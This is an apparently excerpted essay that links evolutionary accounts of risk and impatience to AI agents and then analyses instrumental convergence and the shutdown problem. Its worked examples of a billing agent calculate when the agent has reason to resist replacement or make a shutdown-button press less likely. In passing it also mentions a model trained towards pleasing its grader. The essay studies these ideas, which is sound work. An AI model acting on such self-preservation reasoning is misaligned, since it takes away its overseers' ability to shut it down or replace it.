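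A consistent ranking of outcomes also might not affect what the model does beyond choosing between them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that the choices of seven models fit a utility function well, since it predicted 94 per cent of the choices held out for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges compared texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high with texts written for one it had ranked low. The texts for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

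The models could do better work. When the researchers stressed the importance of doing well, the resulting texts beat texts written without this encouragement 77 per cent of the time. So the models' preferences predicted their choices but gave them no incentive. This weakens the case for treating every consistent ranking as evidence that a model has something at stake. But a promise about a fictional sponsor is a weak incentive, and the models may not have believed it.

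An agent's inconsistency can cost its user money even if the agent has nothing at stake. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked how much that user would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the user to find it exactly as good as another. If the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another, the second should be worth $80 more in a direct comparison. The two kinds of answer often differed by large amounts, even when the researchers averaged over repeated questions. A booking agent that acted on both could pay to swap one flight for another and then pay again to swap back, leaving the user with the original flight and less money.

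## Which attitudes to risk and time come from death and reproduction?

An agent can satisfy all four axioms whether it is bold or timid, patient or impatient. Animals often prefer a steady source of food to a variable one with the same average, and most people would rather have a benefit now than later. Some economists and biologists trace these attitudes to survival and reproduction, and a few derive the axioms from the same source. If they are right, the bird has reasons for caution and impatience that the billing agent may lack.

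### Maximising the chance of survival

In *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, Karni and Schmeidler (1986) derived expected utility from the assumption that an individual tries to maximise its probability of being alive at the end of a period. Acharya and Balvers (2001) point out in *Optimal Lifetime Utility When Time Preference Depends on Survival Probabilities* that this model, which pits the individual against nature, leaves out competition with other individuals.

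Simple arithmetic shows why the two ideas fit together. Let $s(o)$ be the bird's chance of surviving the winter if outcome $o$ occurs. Its overall chance of surviving after action $A$ is

$$P(\text{survive}\mid A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,s(o)$$

which is the formula for expected utility with $s$ in place of $U$. Suppose the nearby hedge gives the bird a 90 per cent chance. The far field gives it 98 per cent if there is plenty of food and 70 per cent if there is none, and the two are equally likely. The field's overall figure is 84 per cent, so the bird should stay with the hedge.

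Independence, the most disputed axiom, also follows. Suppose there is an even chance of a storm that would keep the bird in its nest, with an 80 per cent chance of survival, whatever it had planned. Its overall chance of survival is then 85 per cent if it plans to use the hedge and 82 per cent if it plans to use the field. The possibility of a storm halves the gap between the two plans but can't reverse their order.

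This result depends on survival being the only thing the individual wants, and it doesn't always favour caution. If the hedge holds too little food for the bird to last the night, the bird should fly to the field, however poor the odds.

For the billing agent, $s(o)$ is the same whatever happens, so the formula ranks all its options equal. But the formula works for any single event that an agent wants to make as probable as possible, such as passing a test, and not only for survival. Suppose again that the patch is certain to do 5 points of good, while the rewrite does 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If the pass mark is 5, the agent should patch. If it is 8, the patch is sure to fail, so the agent should gamble on the rewrite. The argument for independence therefore applies to an agent that only wants to pass just as it does to the bird, and the pass mark determines the agent's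 attitude to risk.

### A utility function handed down by natural selection

Birds want food and warmth, and don't calculate their chances of survival. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why, using economists' model of a firm's owner and manager. The owner wants profit, but the manager knows more about the daily business, so the owner's contract leaves the decisions to the manager and rewards him for profit.

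Natural selection corresponds to the owner in this comparison, although it plans nothing. An individual can see where the berries are this week, but such conditions change too quickly for selection to build in a response to each. Selection has, in effect, tested over many generations how a balanced diet affects the number of descendants, which no individual lives long enough to find out. The best arrangement is therefore for the individual to inherit a utility function that makes it want the right mixture of foods, and to find them for itself.

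Robson and Robalino show why it works badly for individuals to want offspring and learn what produces them. Suppose option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that tries each once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie chooses A only two-thirds of the time. An individual born preferring A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for the one that experiments.

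Some evidence suggests that brains contain something like these utilities. In an experiment that Robson and Robalino describe, William Stauffer and colleagues used two monkeys' choices between gambles to work out each monkey's utility function for fruit juice. When the monkeys received unexpected juice, the firing of their dopamine neurons rose with the amount in much the same way as the utilities did.

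*Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn 2003) calls such wants surrogate preferences. People eat because they are hungry, without thinking about their energy reserves, and they go on wanting rich food when it no longer helps them to survive or reproduce. A developer who rewards the billing agent for passing tests is in a similar position to natural selection. The developer can't know which file will contain the next fault, so it makes sense to give the agent a goal and let it search. But the developer can choose any reward, while selection can only preserve preferences whose holders left descendants.

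### One draw for each, or one draw for all

Robson asked in 1996 which attitude to risk would leave the most descendants. In a hypothetical large population that reproduces asexually, offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing. One type always takes a safe option that gives 3 offspring, and another always takes a risky option that gives 1 or 6 with equal chance.

Suppose first that each gambler's luck is independent of everyone else's, as it might be with predators. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk. About half the gamblers have 1 offspring and half have 6, so their numbers grow by the arithmetic mean:

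$$\frac{1+6}{2} = 3.5$$

After ten generations there are about 276,000 gamblers for each one at the start, compared with 59,049 of the safe type, so selection favors the risky option.

Now suppose that all the gamblers in a generation share one draw, as they might with the weather. This is aggregate, or systematic, risk. The population multiplies by 6 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones. Ten generations with five of each leave $6^5 = 7{,}776$ gamblers for each one at the start, far fewer than 59,049. Growth per generation follows the geometric mean:

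$$\sqrt{1 \times 6} \approx 2.45$$

The safe option wins, although the gamblers' *expected* number after ten generations is still about 276,000. A few lucky histories pull up that average. The history in which all ten draws are good has a probability of 1 in 1,024 but contributes more than a fifth of the average. The gamblers finish ahead only if at least seven of the ten draws are good, which has a probability of 17 per cent. Over a hundred generations, their chance of being ahead falls to about 1 per cent.

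*The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) found the same contrast in a model where individuals choose between two actions. Selection produced risk aversion when reproductive risk was systematic and risk neutrality when it was idiosyncratic.

Maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the number of offspring. Sinn therefore argues that evolution selects for logarithmic utility, and offers a proof that a population with this preference will almost certainly come to vastly outnumber any that chooses differently. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, objects that this holds only when all the risk is shared. If some of the risk is independent between individuals, no utility function of an individual's own number of offspring will always favour the same choice as selection.

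Okasha also distinguishes diminishing returns from variation in the number of offspring as reasons for caution. An animal that already has plenty of food may gain few extra offspring from more, so a gamble gives it fewer offspring on average than a guaranteed amount of food equal to the gamble's average. This favours caution even when individuals' risks are independent. Variation in the number of offspring is a separate disadvantage, and in a large population it matters only when individuals share the risk. Okasha illustrates the distinction in people with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a professional gambler who isn't afraid of risk prefers one copy of a book to an even chance of three copies or none, because he has no use for a second copy.

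Under a shared draw, the best type does not always play safe. Suppose a quarter of its members, picked at random in each generation, take the gamble. The average number of offspring is then 3.75 in a good generation and 2.5 in a bad one, and the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{3.75 \times 2.5} \approx 3.06$$

which beats both 3 and 2.45. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Lasting differences between individuals can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) describes a population in which the boldest members value a gamble at its arithmetic mean and the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean. For an even chance of 1 or 6, these values are 3.5 and about 1.7.

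### When selection favours the worse gamble

Robson used shared risk to argue that evolution can favour choices that look irrational. In an example that Okasha retells, each member of a population chooses between two gambles. In the first, a single draw determines whether everyone who chose it has 9 offspring or 1, with equal chance. In the second, each individual has a separate, even chance of 8.5 offspring or 1. An individual that wants offspring should prefer the first, because the odds are the same and the larger outcome is higher. But in the long run, a population taking the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 per generation and one taking the second grows by a factor of 4.75, so selection favours individuals that choose the second.

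Philip Curry replied that these individuals can still maximise expected utility if they care about how many offspring they have relative to the population average. In the bet-hedging population, the safe choice gives 3 offspring whether the average is 3.75 or 2.5, which is 0.8 or 1.2 times the average. The gamble gives 1.6 or 0.4 times the average. Both choices average 1 across the two cases, so nobody can do better by switching. Each offspring is worth more in bad times because it makes up a larger share of the next generation.

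Okasha accepts the mathematics but doubts that evolution could produce creatures with such a preference, because they would have to keep track of how everyone else was doing. He thinks it may be more practical for evolution to produce creatures that simply want food and offspring and so violate expected utility theory. He notes that rats in experiments have violated independence much as people do. This fits his suggestion but doesn't show that shared risk was the cause.

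Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested whether people dislike shared risk. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral person would stack 25 boxes, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. Participants stacked slightly fewer when their choice and the same laser shot also decided the earnings of 30 other people.

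The participants might have been reluctant to gamble with other people's money. In another version, they chose only for themselves but still faced the same laser shot as everyone else, and they were again more cautious. This caution disappeared when their stacks hung from the ceiling, so that they tended to win when others lost. The effect was about as large as the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. It supports Robson's prediction, though a laser shot shared with 30 strangers is very different from a drought shared by a whole population.

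The theory's predictions also depend on how a population lives. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes showed that the penalty for shared risk vanishes if individuals can reproduce at any moment and their age doesn't affect fertility or mortality. Robson and Larry Samuelson then showed that the penalty usually returns when age does matter, for example because the young can't yet breed. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) found that a population grows faster when parents and offspring tend to share a risk than when individuals face it independently or the whole population shares it. Simulations by Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, show that population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime can change which attitude to risk evolves. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences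 in value-based decision-making* found in simulations that adding more competing types to a finite population favoured risk-taking. Reproduction therefore doesn't support a general rule of caution, even for animals.

### Impatience as a chance of dying

Death gives a more direct reason for impatience. Suppose a bird has a 3 per cent chance of dying each year, whatever its age. Food that will arrive in $t$ years helps it only if it is still alive, so food worth $B$ on arrival is now worth

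$$B(1-0.03)^t$$

Food due in a year is worth 97 per cent of the same food now, food due in ten years is worth 74 per cent, and food due in 23 years is worth about half.

A constant chance of dying also keeps the bird's preferences consistent over time. If it prefers 10 meals in six years to 9 meals in five, then after five years it will still prefer 10 meals in a year to 9 immediately, because its chance of dying during the extra year is still 3 per cent. Someone whose discount rate is higher for short delays than for long ones may plan to wait for the larger reward but take the smaller one when it becomes available.

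Acharya and Balvers reach similar conclusions by assuming that people try to maximize their expected lifespan. If the effect of consumption on health doesn't change with age, the discount rate is one divided by the expected number of years left. They suggest that hunter-gatherers who survived early childhood could expect to live another 30 or 35 years, which gives a rate of about 3 per cent. They also predict that wealth can't make people less patient, and cite a study that found discount rates three to five percentage points higher among poorer households. But poor people may have other reasons for impatience, such as urgent bills.

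Robson and Robalino count offspring instead of years of life, which adds population growth as a second source of impatience. In a growing population, a child born early is a larger share of the total and has more time to leave descendants. If the population grows by a factor $\lambda$ each year and an individual survives the year with probability $S$, it should delay reproducing by a year only if it would have at least $\lambda/S$ times as many offspring when it survives. With 1 per cent growth and 97 per cent survival, the ratio is 1.01/0.97, or about 4 per cent more offspring.

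Over human prehistory, however, average population growth must have been close to zero, which leaves only mortality to explain discounting. Robson and Robalino put the ordinary death rate of prehistoric adults at about 2 per cent a year, while many estimates of people's discount rates are nearer 5 per cent. They suggest that rare catastrophes explain the gap. Using data on the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people in Paraguay, they calculate that a population in which nobody died before 45 would grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. Disasters with a probability of 1 per cent a year and only 3 per cent survivors would, together with ordinary deaths, cancel that growth. Such disasters would add about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death but 3.5 points to the discount rate, because the whole population shares the risk.

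This calculation works only if disasters are both severe and fairly frequent. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors once fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000, but one known collapse in nearly a million years is weak support for assuming an average of one disaster a century.

### Ruin

If a shared draw has any chance of leaving no offspring, the geometric mean falls to zero, because growth in other generations cannot reverse extinction. Suppose a gamble gives everyone 10 offspring with probability 0.99 and nobody any offspring with probability 0.01. Its average is 9.9, more than three times the safe option's 3. But a lineage that takes the gamble every generation has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred generations, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred.

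Sinn concludes that avoiding extinction takes absolute priority over growth when another type can avoid it altogether. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues that, because a single generation without offspring ends a lineage, evolution favours behaving as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. Moshe Levy assumes that evolution maximises the probability of having descendants forever, which also implies risk aversion.

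Giving absolute priority to avoiding ruin violates the continuity axiom and makes sense only over an unlimited future. Over ten generations, the gamblers have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and if they survive, there are ten billion times as many of them as at the start. An agent with a short job could reasonably accept a small chance of ruin for a large enough benefit.

It also matters whether a gamble ruins one individual or all those that take it. If each gambler had a separate 1 per cent chance of leaving no offspring, a large population would hardly be affected. When one bird dies, others that made the same choice can still reproduce. Deriving attitudes to risk from individual survival can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same danger than deriving them from reproduction.

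### Why fitness is not utility

These derivations make it easy to confuse fitness, which selection maximises, with utility, which rational agents maximise. Okasha builds his argument on an analogy between the two, but he also finds that evolutionary success and individual rationality diverge in cases like Robson's two gambles. Evolutionary success in those cases depends on whether individuals share one random outcome or each get their own, which makes no difference to an individual that cares only about its own offspring.

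Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, counts Okasha among the defenders of a close connection between fitness and utility, and argues that the connection holds only in special cases. Fitness always concerns the tendency to leave offspring, while utility can represent anything from pleasure to a moral commitment. This makes fitness easier to compare when circumstances change. When prairie dogs change their surroundings by digging tunnels to escape extreme temperatures, a biologist can ask whether this raised their fitness. But if someone who can't get the job he wants comes to prefer the job he has, we can't tell from economic theory alone whether he is better off, because it provides no common scale for his old and new utilities.

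According to Schulz, selection and rational choice lead to the same outcomes if and only if three conditions hold:

- Fitness and utility rank the options in the same order.
- The case involves only one fitness or utility function, or there is a meaningful way to compare utilities across different functions.
- The best option that selection can reach by small improvements is also the best option overall.

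Each condition can fail for a trained machine if we substitute reward for fitness. The reward may rank options differently from the company's goal, as it did with the faulty discount test. If the developer makes the tests easier until the billing agent's existing code passes, the agent's reward rises, but this doesn't show that it has become more successful by any fixed standard. Training usually proceeds by small adjustments, so it can stop at a habit that is better only than similar habits. The fact that training produced an attitude to risk therefore doesn't prove that the attitude is rational.

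### Budgets, deadlines and copies

An artificial agent's impatience often comes from a number that its designers choose. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the value of a reward by a tenth for every step of delay, as a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step would. But the agent isn't dying at that rate, and designers may pick the number because it makes training easier. If an agent handles a company's billing, and correct bills are worth as much to the company next month as today, nothing about the agent's situation justifies the discount.

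A real chance that the work will lose its value can justify a discount rate. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each day that the company will cancel the repair, making unfinished work worthless. A fix that takes ten days then has a 60 per cent chance of being useful, and the agent has good reason to prefer a quicker one that is nearly as good. A constant discount rate would be a mistake if the work has a fixed deadline. If the bills go out on Friday, a fix on Thursday is worth as much as one on Tuesday, but a fix on Saturday is worth far less.

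The usual training objective in reinforcement learning is the average total reward over many attempts. A failed attempt lowers the average but doesn't prevent the next one, so the arithmetic mean applies and variation in reward isn't penalized in itself. The agent may still learn caution if the reward has diminishing returns, as when a reward for correct bills stops rising once every bill is correct. This reason for caution doesn't depend on having offspring. The argument for caution based on the geometric mean loses its support unless something else multiplies the way a population does.

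Money can multiply like this. An agent trading for a user might start with $100 and choose each round between a certain gain of 10 per cent and a gamble with an even chance of gaining 60 per cent or losing 30 per cent. If it stakes a fresh $100 each round, gains and losses add up, and over 20 rounds with ten wins the gamble earns $300, while the safe option earns $200. If it has to reinvest everything, gains and losses multiply, and the gamble with ten wins turns the original $100 into $311, while the safe option turns it into $673.

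The gamble can still be rational for some reinvesting agents. Its expected result after 20 rounds is $1,637 because rare runs of luck raise the average, and a user who owned thousands of such accounts with independent luck could collect close to that average per account. A user with one account will probably do worse by gambling, and has good reason to want a cautious agent if the money is for rent. A population under natural selection has no such choice, because it goes through only one history.

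Similarly, an agent with no need to stay alive can still have reason to avoid ruin. If the billing agent uses up all its computing time on a rewrite that fails, it can't then apply the patch. It should therefore reserve enough time for the patch, unless the rewrite's expected benefit justifies the risk. This reason for caution comes from the budget and the job, and it disappears if the company will supply more time on request.

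The difference between independent and shared risks matters again when an agent has many copies. Suppose a thousand companies each use a copy of the billing agent, and each copy can apply a fast fix that has a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the company's records. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose their records, and specialists can probably restore them. If the failures would all come from a mistake that every copy shares, there is a 99 per cent chance that no company loses its records and a 1 per cent chance that all thousand do. The average loss is ten companies' records in both cases, but a thousand losses at once could overwhelm everyone who might help.

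A single copy may be unable to tell these cases apart, because its own chance of failure is 1 per cent in both. *To maximize or randomize* suggests that people don't necessarily distinguish shared from independent risks in daily life either, and so may apply preferences formed under one kind to the other. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, a 2014 companion paper by Zhang, Brennan and Lo, shows that individuals with highly correlated risks can appear to be selected as a group even if each acts on its own.

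The developer can reduce the danger by making the copies less alike, for example by having some of them use a slower method, just as bet-hedging spreads a population across two options. A copy whose goal covers all thousand companies should also take the shared risk into account. If a copy cares only about one company's bills, it has reason to consider the other 999 only if their failures would delay its own company's recovery, and most of the responsibility for caution falls on the developer.

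## Does having a goal give an agent a reason to keep itself running?

The billing agent has a reason to save computing time, because it needs that time to finish the job. It also can't finish the job if the company switches it off, so an agent that has no need to stay alive may still have a reason to keep itself running.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 about a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot cannot play chess once someone turns it off, so Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, concludes that it will rank being turned off very low and act strongly to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. He calls such tendencies "drives".

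Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. He remarks that people don't have a drive to fill out tax returns, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their ends. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal for the future can often do more towards that goal if it is still around, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

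### A reason that depends on the job

Suppose the billing agent will complete the repair with probability 0.9 if the company leaves it running, and nobody will complete it if the company switches the agent off. We can measure the agent's reason to stay on by the difference this makes to its goal:

$$P(\text{repair}\mid\text{on}) - P(\text{repair}\mid\text{off}) = 0.9 - 0 = 0.9$$

Now suppose the company plans to replace the agent with a newer one that would succeed with probability 0.95. The difference becomes 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so the same reasoning favours letting the company replace it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals decides to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

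The agent must also consider whether its replacement will want the same thing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that a system can protect its goal through copies and proxies, but will usually want to preserve itself too, because it is more certain of its own commitment than of theirs. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the replacement has a different goal and will ignore the repair, the replacement's chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the old agent again has a reason to keep running. It should hand over only if it is at least 94.7 per cent sure that the replacement shares its goal.

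Once the repair is complete, the agent no longer needs to keep running to achieve its goal. It may still have a weak reason to stay on if it isn't certain that the repair worked, but if the chance of a remaining fault is one in a thousand, staying on can add at most 0.001 to the probability of success. The chess robot is different because its goal is to win as many games as possible, so its job never ends.

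Trying to stay on may not be useful to an agent, even when staying on would be. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Suppose the company would replace the billing agent with an older program that has a 0.8 chance of success. The billing agent has a 0.9 chance, but if arguing its case would take so much time that its chance fell to 0.75, it should accept the replacement.

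Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that when an agent has several goals, survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. If the billing agent wants correct bills but also wants to respect the company's decisions, staying on against the company's wishes would serve the first goal but harm the second. We can't tell what the agent has most reason to do until we know how much weight it gives each goal.

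The calculation also assumes that promoting a goal means making it more probable. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promotion is, and considers views based on probability and views based on fit. On a probability view, whether staying on promotes the repair depends on the alternative. The repair is more likely if the agent stays on than if no agent attempts it, but less likely than if the newer agent attempts it.

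### Why this is not a need

The billing agent's reason to keep running can pass to a replacement, and it can end when the job is done. The bird's need for food stays with the bird. If a better forager takes over its territory and raises more chicks, the first bird still starves. Finishing a task doesn't end the need either, because each meal only keeps the bird going until the next.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes the contrast using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case *if* a certain end is to come about. An oak grows and feeds itself by nature, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it and use it for that. Fourie groups AI systems with the bed because their ends come from design, training and deployment. Given such an end and enough time to pursue it, certain conditions become necessary,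 and continuing to run may be one of them. The billing agent would then need electricity for the same reason it needs a password, which is to achieve its end.

It is also less clear what the agent would be preserving. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or copy themselves exactly, so preserving a particular implementation need not matter much to them. He considers preserving final goals more fundamental. The company can restart the billing agent after halting it, so a halt matters only if the repair is urgent. If the company instead deletes the agent and starts an identical copy with the same notes, the repair continues just as well.

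### Desires that give a reason to live

Some goals don't give an agent even an instrumental reason to keep itself running. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which are not. Gorman (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to wear youthful clothing if she lives into her nineties, a desire that gives her no reason to live that long. Wanting to eat whenever one is hungry also gives no reason to stay alive, because a dead person is never hungry.

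Lecture notes from Pomona College apply the distinction to pain. A person can avoid pain by living without it or by being dead, so someone whose desires were all like this would be nearly indifferent between living and dying. Most people also have things they want to live for, such as bringing up a child or finishing a book. Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has lived for centuries by taking an elixir. She finds her life empty and refuses to take any more of it.

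An artificial agent's goal can take either form. The company might tell one agent, "Whenever you are running, answer customers' questions accurately," and another, "Make sure that every customer gets an accurate answer." The first agent succeeds completely even if it never runs again, but the second has a reason to keep running as long as customers have questions that nobody else will answer. The two may behave identically on an ordinary day. The claim that almost any goal makes survival useful depends on how common the second kind of goal is.

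Williams's distinction doesn't quite match the one between the billing agent and the bird. The goal of correct bills resembles a categorical desire in that it isn't conditional on the agent's existence. But a replacement can achieve it, which isn't true of someone's wish to bring up her child herself. A goal gives an agent a reason to continue only if the goal is unconditional and the agent's own continuation helps to achieve it. Neither condition is necessary for a need. Elina Makropulos, for example, needs the elixir to go on living even if she has nothing left to live for.

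### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He uses a random number to represent how much Sia wants each possible outcome. Each number is drawn independently, has the same average, and is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

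For any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours the first has an equally likely mirror image that favours the second. If Sia faces a single choice between accepting shutdown and preventing it, with nothing to decide afterwards, the probability that she will prefer to prevent it is one half.

With more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of action $A$ has standard deviation

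$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if Sia does $A$. An action with one certain outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while one with four equally likely outcomes has only $\sigma/2$, because good and bad outcomes tend to average out. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia can choose between one action with a certain outcome and two with four equally likely outcomes each, the probabilities are about 40, 30 and 30 per cent. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow notes that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

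Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. If she keeps her present desires, she can get whichever she prefers. She might also care about whether her desires change, so Gallow treats getting $a$ with new desires as a third outcome. If all three outcomes have the same distribution of values, getting $a$ with new desires is best only a third of the time, so Sia keeps her desires the other two-thirds.

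The remaining bias favours actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to the other nine, so she has a 90 per cent chance of waiting. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a similar argument about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. The agent tends to avoid shutdown because only the rooms lead to further options. This is consistent with the even odds in the single choice, because an agent that stays on can pick the best of several futures.

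But a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette, and only one begins with the safe option. Other things being equal, if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play roulette.

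Developers don't pick goals at random, so Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made the more realistic assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best performance in training. They considered a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to states it never met in training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that doesn't, provided the agent is patient enough. With nine such states, each function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so at most a tenth of the functions favour shutdown.

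Thorstad objects that the result depends on treating all these functions as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, and listing more things she could do with the snake doesn't change this much. Agents likewise learn general features of situations. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn the feature its developers want. In the o3 experiments described earlier, training moved the model in a definite direction, towards pleasing its grader.

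### May an agent drop its goal?

Gallow assumes that Sia uses her present desires to evaluate every possible future. A further question is whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. An agent that has a goal and believes it must keep running to achieve it is incoherent if it doesn't intend to keep running, but it could become coherent again by giving up the goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that giving up a goal breaks no rule of means-end rationality. Suppose a billing agent whose goal is correct bills has to make a repair that takes two days. On Monday it does all the work it can, and that evening it deletes the goal. On Tuesday it does nothing. The agent breaks no rule on either day, because it takes the available means while it has the goal and has no reason to take any once the goal is gone. Whether it had a good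 reason to give up the goal is a matter of ends-rationality, which concerns the choice of ends.

One objection is that the agent acts irrationally on Monday evening, when it still has the goal and can see that deleting it will leave the bills wrong. Southan and colleagues answer that it isn't irrational for an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. Their critics respond that an agent is means-end irrational when it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it later fails. Someone who intends to take a train on Friday and throws away her only ticket on Monday is already irrational on Monday. The billing agent likewise needs to keep its goal to get the bills right.

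The answer depends largely on what we mean by having a goal. Suppose an agent can correct 50 bills on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. If its goal is to maximize the total number of correct bills, keeping the goal yields 100 and deleting it after Monday yields 50, so deleting it is a mistake by the agent's present standard. If the agent instead judges each day only by the goal it has that day, doing nothing on Tuesday is not a failure if it has no goal by then. Such an agent could even ensure its success by giving itself an easier goal.

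The critics seem right about the first kind of agent, which is the kind Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind. Williams's distinction supports them because, as Pomona College's *Williams on immortality* explains, extinguishing a categorical desire doesn't satisfy it. Southan and colleagues' argument does show that the rule "take the means to your ends" needs an added requirement that an agent judge its future by the ends it has now. Someone who rejects this requirement may also have to say that accepting shutdown is never a mistake, since an agent that isn't running arguably has no goals to fail at.

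Omohundro and Bostrom themselves accept that keeping a goal isn't always the best way to achieve it. An agent might get better deals if it made keeping its promises a final goal and let its trading partners verify that it had. It might also drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter.

### Thornley's theorem

If an agent judges the future by its present goal, it will often care whether someone shuts it down. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves theorems that make this precise. Thornley defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

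He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thorstad's account of the theorem lists six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it ranks as equal.
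- It plans by reasoning backwards from what it expects to choose later.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Given these assumptions, the agent will reliably act to make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and more likely if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

Suppose the button has a 0.5 probability of being pressed if the billing agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Without a press, the repair succeeds with probability 0.9. If a press means the repair fails, the overall chance of success is 0.45 if the agent does nothing, 0.81 if it makes a press less likely and 0.09 if it makes one more likely. If a press instead brings in the better replacement, which succeeds with probability 0.95, the chances are 0.925, 0.905 and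 0.945, so the agent should try to get itself shut down. Thornley counts both preventing and encouraging a press as failures, because people should decide when to press the button.

None of the assumptions involves needs, fear or valuing existence. But Thornley also proves that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed. If an agent gets 1 unit of value each day and has a daily discount factor of $\gamma$, running forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. That is 2 units if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. A designer could weaken the agent's reason to stay on by making it impatient, but it would then be bad at long jobs.

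Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof. He argues that it leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down, and compares the agent to his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but it prefers to drop it if he asks. The first preference is unconditional and the second is conditional on his request. Thornley's theorem concerns unconditional preferences.

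A request can change what an agent believes. Suppose the billing agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that carrying on will damage the company's records. The company would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of cases where this was true and 5 per cent where it wasn't. After a request, the probability of damage is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

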